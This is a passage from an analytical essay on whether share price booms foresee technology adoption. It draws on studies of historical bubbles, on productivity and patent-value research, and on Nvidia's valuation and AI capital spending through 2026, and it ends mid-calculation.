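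It is too early to place humanoids in any of the four outcomes, because the forecasts run to 2035 and most sales so far have not been to the customers the forecasts depend on. Universities and laboratories bought most of Unitree's humanoids, largely for research. Their orders can keep a young company profitable for a few years, but these buyers will never need millions of machines. The first strong evidence for adoption on the scale investors expect would be repeat orders from factories and warehouses that have already tried a few humanoids and counted the hours of work the machines did.

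## What happened after share price booms in earlier technologies

Robot shares have boomed too few times to show how well booms forecast adoption in general. Researchers have compiled larger samples from other technologies and industries, the longest going back to 1825. They chose their cases in different ways, which strongly affects what can be concluded from the results.

### Fifty-one innovations that mattered

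Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018) studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*. They found that 73% of the launches led to a bubble in the makers' shares, meaning a rapid rise in price and then a fall.

They used statistical tests rather than picking out peaks by eye. An earlier version of the work, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (2014), followed the share prices and dividends of companies behind 16 innovations. The published paper cites a 1987 test by the economist Kenneth West that estimates how much a change in dividends should move the share price, given how dividends usually develop and the return investors require. The test then measures how much prices actually moved with dividends, and a large gap between the two suggests a bubble. However, young companies often pay no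 dividends, and investors may have good reasons to expect payouts unlike past ones. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a different test flagged most justified price rises as bubbles, which is a reason to treat the 73% as an upper estimate of how often investors were too optimistic.

Bubbles were larger for innovations that differed more from existing products, were more visible to the public at launch, and had more potential for indirect network effects. A product has these effects when it becomes more useful as other companies make things to go with it, as smartphones did with apps. Radical products and network effects could both lead to large profits, so investors may have been right to pay more for shares in companies that had them. Publicity at launch is a weaker reason to pay more. Ben-David and colleagues found that specialised funds tended to launch when their holdings were in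 the news, and that their returns afterwards were poor.

Investors who bought at the start of a bubble and held until its end beat the market on average, though nobody knew at the time that a bubble was starting. Sorescu and colleagues conclude that the innovations added value in spite of the bubbles. Investors who bought later could still lose money. For example, if a share rises from $20 to $100 and falls back to $40 while $20 in the wider market grows to $30, the early buyer ends up with a third more than the market would have returned, but someone who bought at the top loses 60%.

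The bigger limitation is that the list includes only major innovations. The 73% is the chance that a major innovation had a bubble, whereas an investor during a boom wants to know the chance that the technology will become major. If investors had also bid up ten technologies that never became major, a boom would have marked a major innovation 79% of the time. If they had bid up 63, the figure would be 37%. The list of 51 innovations fits both cases equally well.

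### Technologies that spread without a boom

Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, studied why some technologies have bubbles and others don't. They used the literature on long waves of economic growth to select 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, whether or not a bubble had followed. They then checked their explanation against 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery.

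In their account, a bubble is more likely when it is unclear how companies will make money from the technology, investors can buy shares in companies that specialize in it, a persuasive story aligns people's expectations, and many inexperienced investors are in the market. None of these four conditions measures how widely people will use the technology. Some technologies that met all four had no bubble, so the conditions are only a rough guide to whether one will happen.

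The absence of a share price boom is poor evidence that a technology will stay small. Insulin transformed the treatment of diabetic children without any speculation in shares, and polyester and the laser had no boom and bust. A technology can also spread with little effect on share prices because diversified or private companies make it, as with Waymo's driverless taxis.

Radio had both a share price boom and wide adoption. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount that shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading American radio company, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at their peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Meanwhile, the proportion of American households with a radio rose from about 40% in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940. Even counting dividends, RCA's shares did not regain their 1929 level until the 1960s, by which time the company made most of its money from television.

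Shares in Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company once jumped for a reason that had little to do with how many people would use the telephone. In 1879 the company struggled to sell new shares at $50, half their face value. It then settled its patent dispute with the telegraph company Western Union, and each agreed to stay out of the other's business. Within months the last of the new shares sold for $600. Investors had learned that Bell would face less competition, which was good for its profits but, if anything, would make the telephone more expensive and slower to spread.

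Cleveland and London financed the same electric lighting system differently, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with his arc lamps in 1879, and a company in London sold the same system from 1882. In Cleveland, a small network of wealthy local businessmen financed the industry and rarely traded their shares. The London Stock Exchange listed small companies and let traders settle their accounts every two weeks, so they could buy shares they couldn't yet pay for. British electrical companies attracted about £7 million in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, the shares of the main Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

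Investors in the two cities invested in the same lamps, but only London had a boom, and London adopted electric light later. After the crash, Parliament passed a restrictive law with the gas companies' support, and London still had little electric light well into the 1890s, while New York and Paris were lit by it. The gas companies might have obtained such a law without a crash, so the boom may not have caused the delay. But someone who used share prices in 1882 to predict which city would adopt electric light first would have chosen the wrong one.

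Goldfarb and Kirsch chose important technologies whether or not they had a bubble, so they could compare those that had one with those that did not. Because they chose for importance, their sample can't show how often investors bid up technologies that failed.

### How often a steep rise ends in a crash

Choosing industries by share price alone avoids both kinds of selection. Greenwood and colleagues looked for every American industry whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points, excluding industries that were recovering from a slump. They found 40 such run-ups between 1928 and 2012. In 21 of them, the industry's shares fell 40% or more from a high point within the next two years.

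A crash is more likely after a steeper rise in share prices. The chance of a crash in a randomly chosen two-year period is 14%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is It Possible to Identify Bubbles* (2017).

| Industry's gain over two years, beyond the market's | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| No condition | 14% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Even so, the average return after a run-up was unremarkable. The 40 industries gained an average of 7% over the next year. Over two years, both they and the wider market gained nothing. The industries that crashed lost 42% on average over that period, and the others gained 46%. Results abroad were similar. Of 107 run-ups in 31 countries between 1987 and 2012, 53 ended in a crash, and the average return over two years matched that of the local market.

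An investor who sold every industry after a run-up would therefore have gained nothing on average. Health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for three more years. Even in the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30% on average before peaking about six months after the run-up met the definition.

On average, a share price that has doubled is not too high, but it is an unusually uncertain forecast. Computer software shares, for example, met the definition of a run-up in August 1978, October 1992 and March 1999. Over the next two years they gained 128%, gained 42% and lost 36%, respectively. People used more software after all three dates, so growing use did not prevent a crash. Sales growth also did not help predict which American run-ups would crash, though it had some predictive power abroad. More useful signs were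 a sudden acceleration in prices and newer companies' shares rising faster than older ones'.

Nine of the 21 crashes followed run-ups in 1928 and 1929 or in 1999 and 2000, when several related industries rose and fell together, so the 40 run-ups are not independent cases. The industries include steel, restaurants and coal, so the figures describe steep share price rises in general. Nobody matched them with data on how widely people used the products.

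### A year's warning

Among these earlier samples, only one study tested whether share prices rose before a new product's sales took off, moving from slow to rapid growth. Markovitch and Golder (2008), in *Using Stock Prices to Predict Market Events*, found that the makers' shares strongly beat the stock market in the year before takeoff. Firms whose shares did badly in the year of takeoff and the year after were 9.5 times as likely as other firms to leave the product's market at any given time.

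This is evidence that investors anticipate takeoffs, but only a short time ahead. A year before takeoff, they may already know of a company's rising orders, a cheaper version of its product or a deal with a large retailer. Looking only at technologies that took off also leaves out the share price rises that no takeoff followed.

It is easy to find share price rises that turned out to be false alarms. *Scholarly Insights* (2017), a research digest from the American Marketing Association, describes a study of how investors reacted when American carmakers announced upcoming models. The researchers found that these reactions did not predict how the cars later performed, and warned managers not to rely on them. Investors welcomed the Chevrolet SSR, a pickup truck with a folding roof, in 2003, but the company dropped it after three years of poor sales. A car model is a much smaller thing than a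 new technology, but investors also know far more about selling cars than about selling something entirely new.

### The internet after 2000

The dot-com boom was the rise in internet shares in the late 1990s. The NASDAQ index then fell from March 2000 to September 2002, losing $4.4 trillion of market value, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. Adjusted for inflation, the index did not regain its peak until January 2018. Even an investor who bought the whole index at the peak, and so was certain to own the eventual winners, waited almost eighteen years to break even before dividends.

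The online toy shop eToys was among the losers. In February 2000 investors valued it at $7.7 billion, a third more than the Toys "R" Us chain, which sold as much in a day as eToys had in all of 1999. Its chief executive said the company was losing money fast on purpose, to build its brand. It closed in March 2001, after its shares had fallen from $86 to nine cents. Investors were right that people would buy toys online, and Toys "R" Us went bankrupt in 2017.

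Cisco is a harder case because it succeeded. It makes routers and switches, which direct traffic across networks, and in March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. The table shows its record alongside the number of internet users, as estimated by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Cisco's sales figures come from its annual reports, for financial years ending in July.

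| Year | Internet users worldwide | Cisco's sales | Cisco's share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 0.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $80 (March peak) |
| 2002 | about 0.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $13 (year-end) |
| 2005 | about 1 billion | $24.8 billion | $17 (year-end) |
| 2010 | about 2 billion | $40.0 billion | $20 (year-end) |
| 2025 | about 6 billion | $56.7 billion | $80 (December) |

Cisco's sales reached $22.3 billion in 2001, then fell in each of the next two years, even though the number of people online kept rising quickly. Customers had bought far more equipment than they needed. Cisco then recovered, and by 2010 its yearly profit had nearly tripled to $7.8 billion, but anyone who had bought its shares at the peak had still lost three quarters of their money.

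Cisco's investors lost money because its shares started at such a high price. In March 2000 the company was worth more than $500 billion, about 190 times its yearly profit. For investors to earn 10% a year without dividends, it would have had to be worth about $1.3 trillion in 2010. At 20 times earnings, that would have required a profit of $65 billion, eight times what Cisco earned. Share buybacks lowered the required profit somewhat, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

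Cisco's shares passed their old closing high of $80.06 in December 2025, according to Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high*. Vlastelica and Reinicke (2025), in *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*, attribute the recovery largely to spending on AI. Consumer prices had risen by almost 90% in the meantime, so $80 bought roughly half as much. In May 2026 the share price reached $119, and Cisco's quarterly sales of $15.8 billion were not far below its sales for the whole 2000 financial year. Its market value was then over $450 billion, according to Estrada (2026) in *Critical infrastructure for the AI era*, but this was still less than in 2000. The share price recovered before the market value because Cisco had bought back many of its shares, so each remaining share represented a larger part of the company.

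Investors in 2000 were right that almost everyone in rich countries would soon be online. But the number of users grew more slowly in percentage terms after the boom, increasing about tenfold between 1995 and 2000 and only two and a half times in the next five years. Forecasts of internet traffic were much less accurate. Telecoms executives often said that traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, while Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would have grown eightfold at Odlyzko's rate and almost 2,000-fold at the executives' rate. Telecoms companies borrowed and built for something like the executives' rate.

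### Booms that pay for adoption

Besides reflecting outsiders' forecasts, a share price boom can help a technology spread, because it lets companies raise money cheaply and spend it on spreading the technology. Sorescu and colleagues found that companies typically sold new shares during bubbles and raised more in bigger bubbles. According to *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), a press release from INFORMS, the association that published the paper, the new capital was associated with faster and stronger growth in awareness of the innovation, even after the bubble had burst.

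In *Kindleberger Cycles*, Morck (2021) argues that the recurring cycle of mania, panic and crash described by the historian Charles Kindleberger may be good for society even though investors lose. Morck starts from estimates that corporate research returns 10% to 15% a year to the company that pays for it but 40% to 85% to the economy as a whole, because other companies build on the results. Profit-seeking companies therefore do too little research.

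Suppose a project would return 12% a year to the company and 60% to society. If investors require 15% for the risk, the company won't go ahead. In a boom, investors in fashionable technologies copy one another and pay prices that will give them a much lower return, perhaps 5%. The company can then raise the money cheaply and go ahead. After the crash the investors are poorer, but what they paid for remains. Morck's examples are the electric power grids of the 1920s, which outlasted the crash of 1929, and the internet, which outlasted the crash of 2000. Booms may matter most for networks, because a telephone is useless until other people have one, and few investors will pay for a network unless they believe that people will join it.

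If Morck is right, investors may have caused the adoption that followed a boom, so adoption alone doesn't show that they foresaw it. A forecast that a city will have electric light within five years is more likely to come true if the people who believe it buy shares in the company that lays the cables. Share prices can therefore correlate with later adoption even if investors know nothing special about the technology.

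However, the estimates behind the argument are averages for all corporate research, and projects that get funded only in a boom are probably worse than average. Consistent with this, Morck reports that the return to society from listed companies' research rose in the early 1990s, then fell from the middle of the decade as capital poured in. That return stayed well above the companies' own returns, so the extra research may still have been worthwhile.

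Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) found in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* that during bubbles a new patent raised its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justified. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they argue that speculation does not significantly change what companies produce or the quality of their patents, because a soaring share price does not instantly bring new factories or better researchers. This argument applies more to established companies with patents than to start-ups, which may not exist without the boom.

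The clearest case of waste is the excess fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s. One of them, Global Crossing, listed assets of $22 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it the following year for $250 million, which values the whole business at about $400 million. The new owner could charge far less for capacity than the original shareholders and lenders needed to recover their costs. Cheap capacity helped internet use to grow, which fits Morck's argument. But the same money spent a few years later would have bought better equipment, and in the meantime it could have paid for something people needed sooner.

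Money raised in a share price boom increases adoption only if it reaches the people who build or improve the technology and pays for something others can use after a bankruptcy. Money spent laying fibre-optic cable met both conditions. The money eToys spent selling toys at a loss left almost nothing for others to use. Most of the proceeds from Unimation's flotation went to its parent company instead of into new robots. London's lighting boom raised millions of pounds, but the city went another decade without widespread electric lighting.

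A share price boom can help cause the adoption it seems to predict. When a technology depends on expensive networks that companies finance by selling shares, a boom helps pay for those networks, so later adoption is weak evidence that investors had more foresight than other people. When customers pay for the machines, as carmakers do for robots, a boom does less to bring about adoption, so a correct prediction is better evidence of foresight.

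## Statistical tests of whether share prices lead productivity

The record includes a few dozen booms, most of which have more than one plausible explanation. Economists have also tested the link between share prices and technology with regressions, which include quiet quarters and obscure inventions as well as famous ones. Most of these studies measure technological progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. TFP is an indirect measure of adoption and can rise for reasons unrelated to automation, but machines that spread widely and save labour should eventually raise it.

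### Share price surprises

Beaudry and Portier's *Stock Prices, News and Economic Fluctuations* (2004, published in the American Economic Review in 2006) compares the S&P 500, adjusted for inflation and population, with the total factor productivity (TFP) of private nonfarm businesses. It uses quarterly US data from 1948 to 2000.

Share prices react to productivity that has already improved, so a simple correlation between the two would be weak evidence of foresight. Beaudry and Portier therefore predicted share prices and total factor productivity (TFP) from the previous five quarters of both, and kept only the difference between actual and predicted share prices. They then removed any part of that difference associated with an unpredicted change in TFP in the same quarter. Suppose shares end a quarter 5% above the prediction and TFP ends it 0.5% above, and an unpredicted 1% rise in TFP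 usually comes with an unpredicted 4% rise in share prices. Current productivity then accounts for 2 of the 5 points, and the other 3 may reflect news about the future.

They also started from productivity and identified the surprises that changed TFP permanently. These were almost identical to the share price surprises, with a correlation of 0.97. Share prices moved straight away, while TFP hardly changed at first. If technology always improved without warning, the productivity surprises would have raised TFP at once and been uncorrelated with the share price surprises.

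The length of the delay depends on how productivity is measured. In a boom, companies run their machines for longer and staff work harder, so output rises faster than recorded labour and capital even if technology stays the same. Without a correction for this, total factor productivity (TFP) peaked about a year after share prices rose. With a correction, it took three to four years to rise above its starting level, which Beaudry and Portier find more believable. In *The News View of Economic Fluctuations*, they found that unexpected changes in share prices also came before most long-run movements in TFP in Japan.

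The data cover 53 years, or 212 quarters, but contain only 13 separate four-year periods, so the result rests on far fewer than 212 independent cases. The main model also assumes that share prices and productivity follow a common long-run trend. Tests rejected neither that assumption nor its opposite, though a version of the model without it gave similar results. Beaudry and Portier warn against concluding that the stock market is efficient. Prices rose before productivity on average, but they may have risen far too much or too little, and the period could include bubbles. Rising share prices may also have caused some of the productivity gains by making new technology easier to finance, as in Morck's argument.

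### What survived later challenges

Barsky and Sims (2011), in *News Shocks and Business Cycles*, distrusted methods that project productivity into the indefinite future, because small errors in the model add up. They used 191 quarters of American data to find the surprise that was unrelated to current total factor productivity (TFP) but best explained TFP over a limited number of years ahead. Share prices and consumer confidence rose with this surprise, but output, investment and hours worked fell at first. Beaudry and Portier had instead found an immediate boom, and attributed about half of business-cycle fluctuations to such news. Barsky and Sims also found that it did not explain the fall in output in four of the six American recessions between 1961 and 2007.

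Part of the dispute came from revisions to the productivity data. Kurmann and Sims (2019), in *Revisions in Utilization-Adjusted TFP and Robust Identification of News Shocks*, examined the standard American series, which the economist John Fernald maintains. Fernald had changed his estimates of how intensively companies use workers and machines. Quarterly growth in the 2007 version of his series has a correlation of only 0.56 with growth in the 2014 version for the same quarters. When Kurmann and Sims repeated Barsky and Sims's method, hours worked fell after good news in the old data but rose in the new data.

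Kurmann and Sims then looked for the surprise that explained the most variation in TFP at a distant date, without assuming anything about its immediate effect. The surprise had no significant effect on TFP for several quarters, then raised it steadily, and accounted for at least 70% of TFP's variation over long periods. Asset prices responded at once. The number of books published on technology and an index of new technical standards did too, which suggests that the surprise was news about technology. Hours worked fell at first, whichever version of the data they used.

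The 70% figure is partly a product of the method, which picks the surprise with the largest share. Kilian, Plante and Richter, in *Jointly Estimating Macroeconomic News and Surprise Shocks*, tested the method on simulated data with known answers. The estimates were strongly biased even when productivity contained no measurement error, and they also varied widely in samples of realistic size. Barsky, Basu and Lee (2014), in *Whither News Shocks?*, found that economic activity moved either somewhat ahead of TFP or in step with it, depending on the details of their model.

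The evidence that good news about technology sets off an immediate boom is therefore weak. There is stronger evidence that asset prices move before long-run gains in productivity, since Beaudry and Portier, Barsky and Sims, and Kurmann and Sims all found this using different methods.

Barsky and Sims chose their surprises by their effect on later productivity and then checked how prices had responded, as did Kurmann and Sims. These tests don't show how often productivity gains follow a rise in share prices, which is what an investor in a boom needs to know. Beaudry and Portier's share price surprises do address that question, but they include everything that moved shares apart from current productivity, such as interest rates and changes in investors' mood. An index of 500 companies also can't show which technology the news was about.

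### Putting a dollar value on a patent

Patents allow a much finer test because each has an owner and a date. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) matched 1.8 million American patents granted between 1926 and 2010 to listed companies. The patent office announces its grants on Tuesdays, so the paper measured how far the owner's shares beat or trailed the market from the Tuesday of the grant to that Thursday.

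Amazon's shares rose 34% in the two days after it received a patent in November 2001 for recommending products based on customers' shopping carts, which added $900 million to its market value. But shares move for many reasons over three days, and Kogan and colleagues estimate that patent news accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation around grants. They therefore used a statistical filter to estimate how much of each movement came from the patent, assuming that a patent can't have a negative value and that the other movements follow a bell curve.

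Kogan and colleagues multiplied the filtered percentage by the company's market value. Since the patent office approves about 56% of applications, investors had already priced in roughly that chance of success, and the announcement added only the remaining 44% of the patent's value to the company's market value. They therefore multiplied the result by 1/0.44, or about 2.27. If a company received several patents on one day, they divided the value equally among them.

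The table applies their formula to a hypothetical $1 billion company that receives one patent and whose shares typically move about 4% relative to the market over three days.

| Shares relative to the market | Part due to the patent | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 3% ahead | 0.40% | $9.1 million |
| Level | 0.38% | $8.7 million |
| 3% behind | 0.37% | $8.4 million |

The share price reaction barely changes a patent's estimated value, because the filter treats nearly all of the reaction as noise. The same reactions would produce twice these values for a company worth $2 billion. Differences between patents' estimated values therefore mostly reflect the size of the companies that own them and how much those companies' shares usually move.

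A comparison with citations confirms that the signal is weak for a single patent. Among patents of the same technology and year, those with about twice as many later citations had a 13% higher estimated value. Among patents granted to the same company in the same year, the difference was only 0.3%. This small difference was still more than chance, because it disappeared when Kogan and colleagues gave the patents random grant dates within the year.

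### What patent values predict

A company's total patent value over a year is a more useful measure. Kogan and colleagues divided this total by the company's book assets, the value of its assets in its accounts, and followed 15,787 companies between 1950 and 2010. About a third of them ever filed a patent. The figures below show the five-year change associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in patent value, either the company's own or its competitors'.

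| | Company's own patents | Competitors' patents |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | +4.6% | −3.8% |
| Output | +3.2% | −5.1% |
| Employees | +2.5% | −2.7% |

Measuring patents by citations instead of share prices showed a smaller profit gain for the owner, 2.5%, and no sign of harm to competitors. Share prices therefore added information about who would gain and lose from an invention.

Some of that information may come from the company's overall market value, which enters the calculation directly. If investors expect a company to grow, its patents will look valuable even if they have nothing to do with the growth. Kogan and colleagues checked this by dividing by market value instead of book assets, which reduced the effects by about a third. They also used differences in states' research tax credits, which change how much companies innovate for reasons unrelated to their prospects, and found stronger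 effects.

An index for the whole economy divides the total value of each year's patents by national output. A one-standard-deviation rise in this index preceded a 6.5% rise in output per person and a 3.4% rise in total factor productivity (TFP) over five years. A different statistical model gave only about 2% for output and 0.6% to 1% for TFP. The index had three main waves, in the 1930s, the 1960s and early 1970s, and the 1990s and 2000s, so it offers few independent cases.

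### Patent values during share price run-ups

Kogan and colleagues' results are averages over many decades, most of them without a boom in the industry concerned. Haddad and colleagues applied the same patent values to industries whose shares had recently soared. Using Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a run-up, they identified 74 combinations of industry and year between 1962 and 2017. They compared the same companies inside and outside these periods and estimated that investors overpay for new patents by 40% during bubbles.

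Patents were worth about 30% more during a run-up, and a company's yearly total of patent value was 40% to 50% higher, but later profits did not improve to match, so investors seem to have paid too much. They could still tell good patents from bad ones to some extent, since the link between a patent's value and its later citations was nearly five times as strong during run-ups as outside them.

The profit data are too noisy to show how far prices rose beyond what was justified. The link between a company's citations and its profits was about a third stronger than usual three years after a run-up, but only about half as strong as usual after five years. Either difference could be due to chance, so a 40% improvement at three years would be hard to rule out. The definition of a run-up also includes some justified booms, although Haddad and colleagues argue that this makes the gap between prices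 and outcomes look smaller than it is.

The results for competitors are more informative about whole industries. Outside run-ups, a company's share price tended to fall when its competitors innovated, and its sales suffered. During run-ups, the damage to sales was nearly the same, but the fall in the share price disappeared on two of the three measures and more than halved on the third.

Haddad and colleagues explain this by assuming that investors agree on the prospects of an industry but disagree about which companies will win. Each company's shares end up with the people who believe in it most, and those people don't regard a competitor's invention as a threat. Suppose ten start-ups compete for a market that will make one of them worth $10 billion. If each start-up's shareholders believe that it has a 30% chance of winning, the ten companies are together valued at $30 billion, three times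 what the winner will be worth, even if all the investors have correctly forecast the size of the market.

### Market value as evidence of hidden investment

Productivity statistics can also lag behind share prices because national accounts miss much of what companies spend on retraining staff and redesigning their work. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) studied general-purpose technologies, such as computers, that many industries can use. Companies usually have to make these changes before they benefit from such technologies.

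For example, suppose a warehouse company spends $1 million on software and $4 million worth of staff time on learning to use it and reorganising the work. The statistics include the staff's hours but not the improvements they made to the warehouse, so productivity seems to fall. When the new methods start to raise output, there is no recorded investment to explain the increase, so productivity seems to grow faster than it does. The J-curve is named for this dip and later rise. Beaudry and Portier had suggested that unrecorded investment in learning might explain why TFP seemed to dip after good news in some of their estimates.

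Share prices can help estimate the missing part. If investors understand what the warehouse company has done, its market value should rise by about $5 million, although its accounts show only $1 million of new assets. The difference is an estimate of the hidden investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this reasoning to American data on research spending, software and computer hardware. With hidden investment included, TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. The adjustment added about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over that period, mostly because of software. They found that the effect of AI-related investment was still small in 2018, but growing.

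This method assumes that investors value companies correctly, so it can't test whether they do. If a boom raised the warehouse company's value by $10 million instead of $5 million, the same calculation would give $9 million of hidden investment instead of $4 million. The method does show that flat productivity a few years into a boom is only weak evidence that investors are wrong, so a correct forecast is hard to distinguish from a wrong one while the boom lasts.

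### Market, patent or sector

The evidence most consistently supports whole-market share prices as a predictor, but only of the direction of long-run productivity, and with a delay of several quarters to four years. They are of little use for forecasting robot adoption, because a rise in the S&P 500 could reflect news about any technology or have nothing to do with technology.

Patent values are more informative about particular companies, provided that there are many patents to add up. They predict profit best. Kogan and colleagues estimated that patents accounted for up to 0.8 percentage points a year of profit growth among listed companies, but only 0.1 points of output growth. Patents can keep competitors out, which raises profits but may slow adoption, as with Bell's telephones. An increase in one robot maker's patent values is therefore better evidence that it will take business from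 other makers than that factories will install more robots.

The combined value of a fashionable sector is the weakest of the three signals, although it is what people usually have in mind when they treat robot shares as a forecast. Haddad and colleagues found that when a sector was in fashion, patent values rose most out of line with results and share prices stopped reflecting the harm competitors do to one another. Ben-David and colleagues found poor returns for specialised funds, which supports the same conclusion without relying on patents. Until a run-up has ended, comparing companies within the sector is safer than forecasting from their combined value.

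## What AI share prices and AI investment imply

AI share prices began to climb soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, nobody can say whether the climb has ended, but the earliest prices are old enough to compare with results. AI investment is a second kind of forecast that can be checked, because a few very large companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars in the expectation of future profits.

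### Nvidia and C3.ai after May 2023

Nvidia designs the chips that companies use to train and run most AI models. Its data centre business made up 93% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so it is close to being purely an AI equipment company.

Investors didn't see the AI boom coming. Nvidia's shares lost half their value in 2022. They doubled between the start of 2023 and 24 May, although sales in the company's latest results were a fifth lower than a year earlier. That evening Nvidia forecast sales of $11 billion for the next quarter, when analysts had expected about $7 billion, and within a week the company was worth about $1 trillion.

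In 2023, Nvidia was worth about $1 trillion, or about 230 times the $4.4 billion profit of its last full financial year. For investors to earn 10% a year without dividends, it would have to be worth $2.6 trillion in 2033. At 20 times earnings, that would require a yearly profit of $130 billion, about thirty times its profit at the time. Nvidia reported a profit of $125 billion for the two quarters to October 2026.

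| Date | Nvidia's market value | Profit in the quarter ending around then | Value as a multiple of four times that profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2023 | about $1.0 trillion | $2.0 billion | 122 |
| End of October 2023 | $1.0 trillion | $9.2 billion | 27 |
| End of October 2024 | $3.3 trillion | $19.3 billion | 42 |
| End of October 2025 | $4.9 trillion | $31.9 billion | 39 |
| Early December 2026 | about $3.4 trillion | $65.3 billion | 13 |

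Investors were slow to recognise the technology. They anticipated Nvidia's sales by a few months but greatly underestimated them. The company's market value hardly moved between May and October 2023 while its quarterly profit more than quadrupled, so shares that had looked extravagantly priced in May were cheap relative to profit by the autumn.

Nvidia is a biased example, because people remember it for having succeeded. Shares in C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software to large organisations, roughly quadrupled on the same enthusiasm in the first half of 2023, which valued the company at about $5 billion. That was nearly 20 times its yearly sales of $267 million, and its losses were about as large as its sales. If investors wanted 15% a year from such a risky company, it needed a yearly profit of about $1 billion by 2033. Its sales reached $389 million in the year to April 2025,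 with a loss of $289 million, and then began to fall. By the end of 2025 the shares had lost about two thirds of their value, even though businesses were using far more AI than in 2023.

In mid-2023, Nvidia traded at 37 times sales, a higher multiple than C3.ai's. An investor who chose C3.ai over Nvidia for that reason would have made the worse investment.

### Prices and use at the end of 2026

In November 2026 Nvidia's value moved by a trillion dollars because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left and came back, which had little to do with how many companies use AI. He resigned on 12 November after a personal scandal. By 20 November the company was worth roughly $3 trillion, even though it had announced three days earlier that its profit had doubled. The board rehired him on 23 November, and the shares rose 31% that day, as Hong (2026) reports in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price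 on Jensen Huang*. The S&P 500 gained nearly 5% by noon, mostly from other companies. Nvidia then lost about 16% by early December, according to The News International's *Nvidia shares slide 16% as bets on Jensen Huang’s departure rise* (2026). It had disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls, and several reports said that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets.

At a market value of about $3.4 trillion, Nvidia no longer needs much profit growth to justify its share price. A buyer who wants 10% a year, ignoring dividends and share buybacks, needs the company to be worth $8.7 trillion in ten years. At 20 times earnings, it would have to earn about $440 billion a year by then, which means profits growing just over 5% a year from the latest quarter's rate. Buyers of Fanuc in January 2026 needed growth of about 14% a year. Nvidia expects revenue in its current quarter to be 12% higher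 than in the previous quarter, so investors seem to doubt that its present profits will last. The scandal and the accounting problem may explain part of the low price.

Valuations of private companies are harder to interpret because they change only when a company sells shares, and between sales pessimists have no easy way to bet against the company. Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February, about double its valuation five months earlier.

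The main official measure of AI use is a US Census Bureau survey of about 1.2 million businesses. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10% of respondents used AI to produce goods or services in October 2025, up 4.0 percentage points in a year and 6.3 in two years. The bureau then began asking a broader question, whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions". On that wording, 19.8% of businesses used AI in late April 2026, and 23.0% expected to within six months. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, 35.3% used it in late March.

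Between October 2023 and October 2025, the share of businesses using AI rose 2.7-fold, while Nvidia's quarterly revenue roughly tripled and its market value rose nearly fivefold. Over the following year, its revenue doubled while its market value fell by about a third. Nvidia's share price was therefore a good guide to the direction of AI use at first but a poor one afterwards.

So far Nvidia is one of the cases of adoption and profit, but the AI boom is young, and the American robot boom also looked justified after three years. Equipment makers are especially vulnerable to a reversal if their customers have bought too much, as Cisco's had by 2000. Whether Nvidia's customers are also buying too much depends on what they expect to earn from the chips.

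### What $755 billion of spending implies

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, count capital investment among the inputs to AI forecasts that carry predictive information, because investors have something to lose. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to extract that information from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

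| Year | Capital spending by the five companies | As a share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Most of the 2026 figure comes from the companies' own forecasts. No company had published a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's figure from signed contracts and other commitments. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of output in the late 1990s.

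They argue that managers wouldn't spend this much unless they expected at least to break even. In their model, a company keeps adding capital until the last dollar only just pays for itself. They assume that investors want a return of 15% a year from AI and that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value every year, so the last dollar must bring in 40 cents a year. The amount of capital at which this happens is proportional to productivity, so if the AI sector becomes twice as productive, its companies add capital until they have twice as much.

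They then work backwards from the spending. If the $155 billion of 2022 was just enough to replace worn-out equipment, the five companies owned $620 billion of it. Suppose productivity, and with it the desired amount of capital, rises by a factor m. The companies must buy the extra capital, replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. Their total spending from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, so, in billions:

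2,452 = 620 × (m − 1) + 155 + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m

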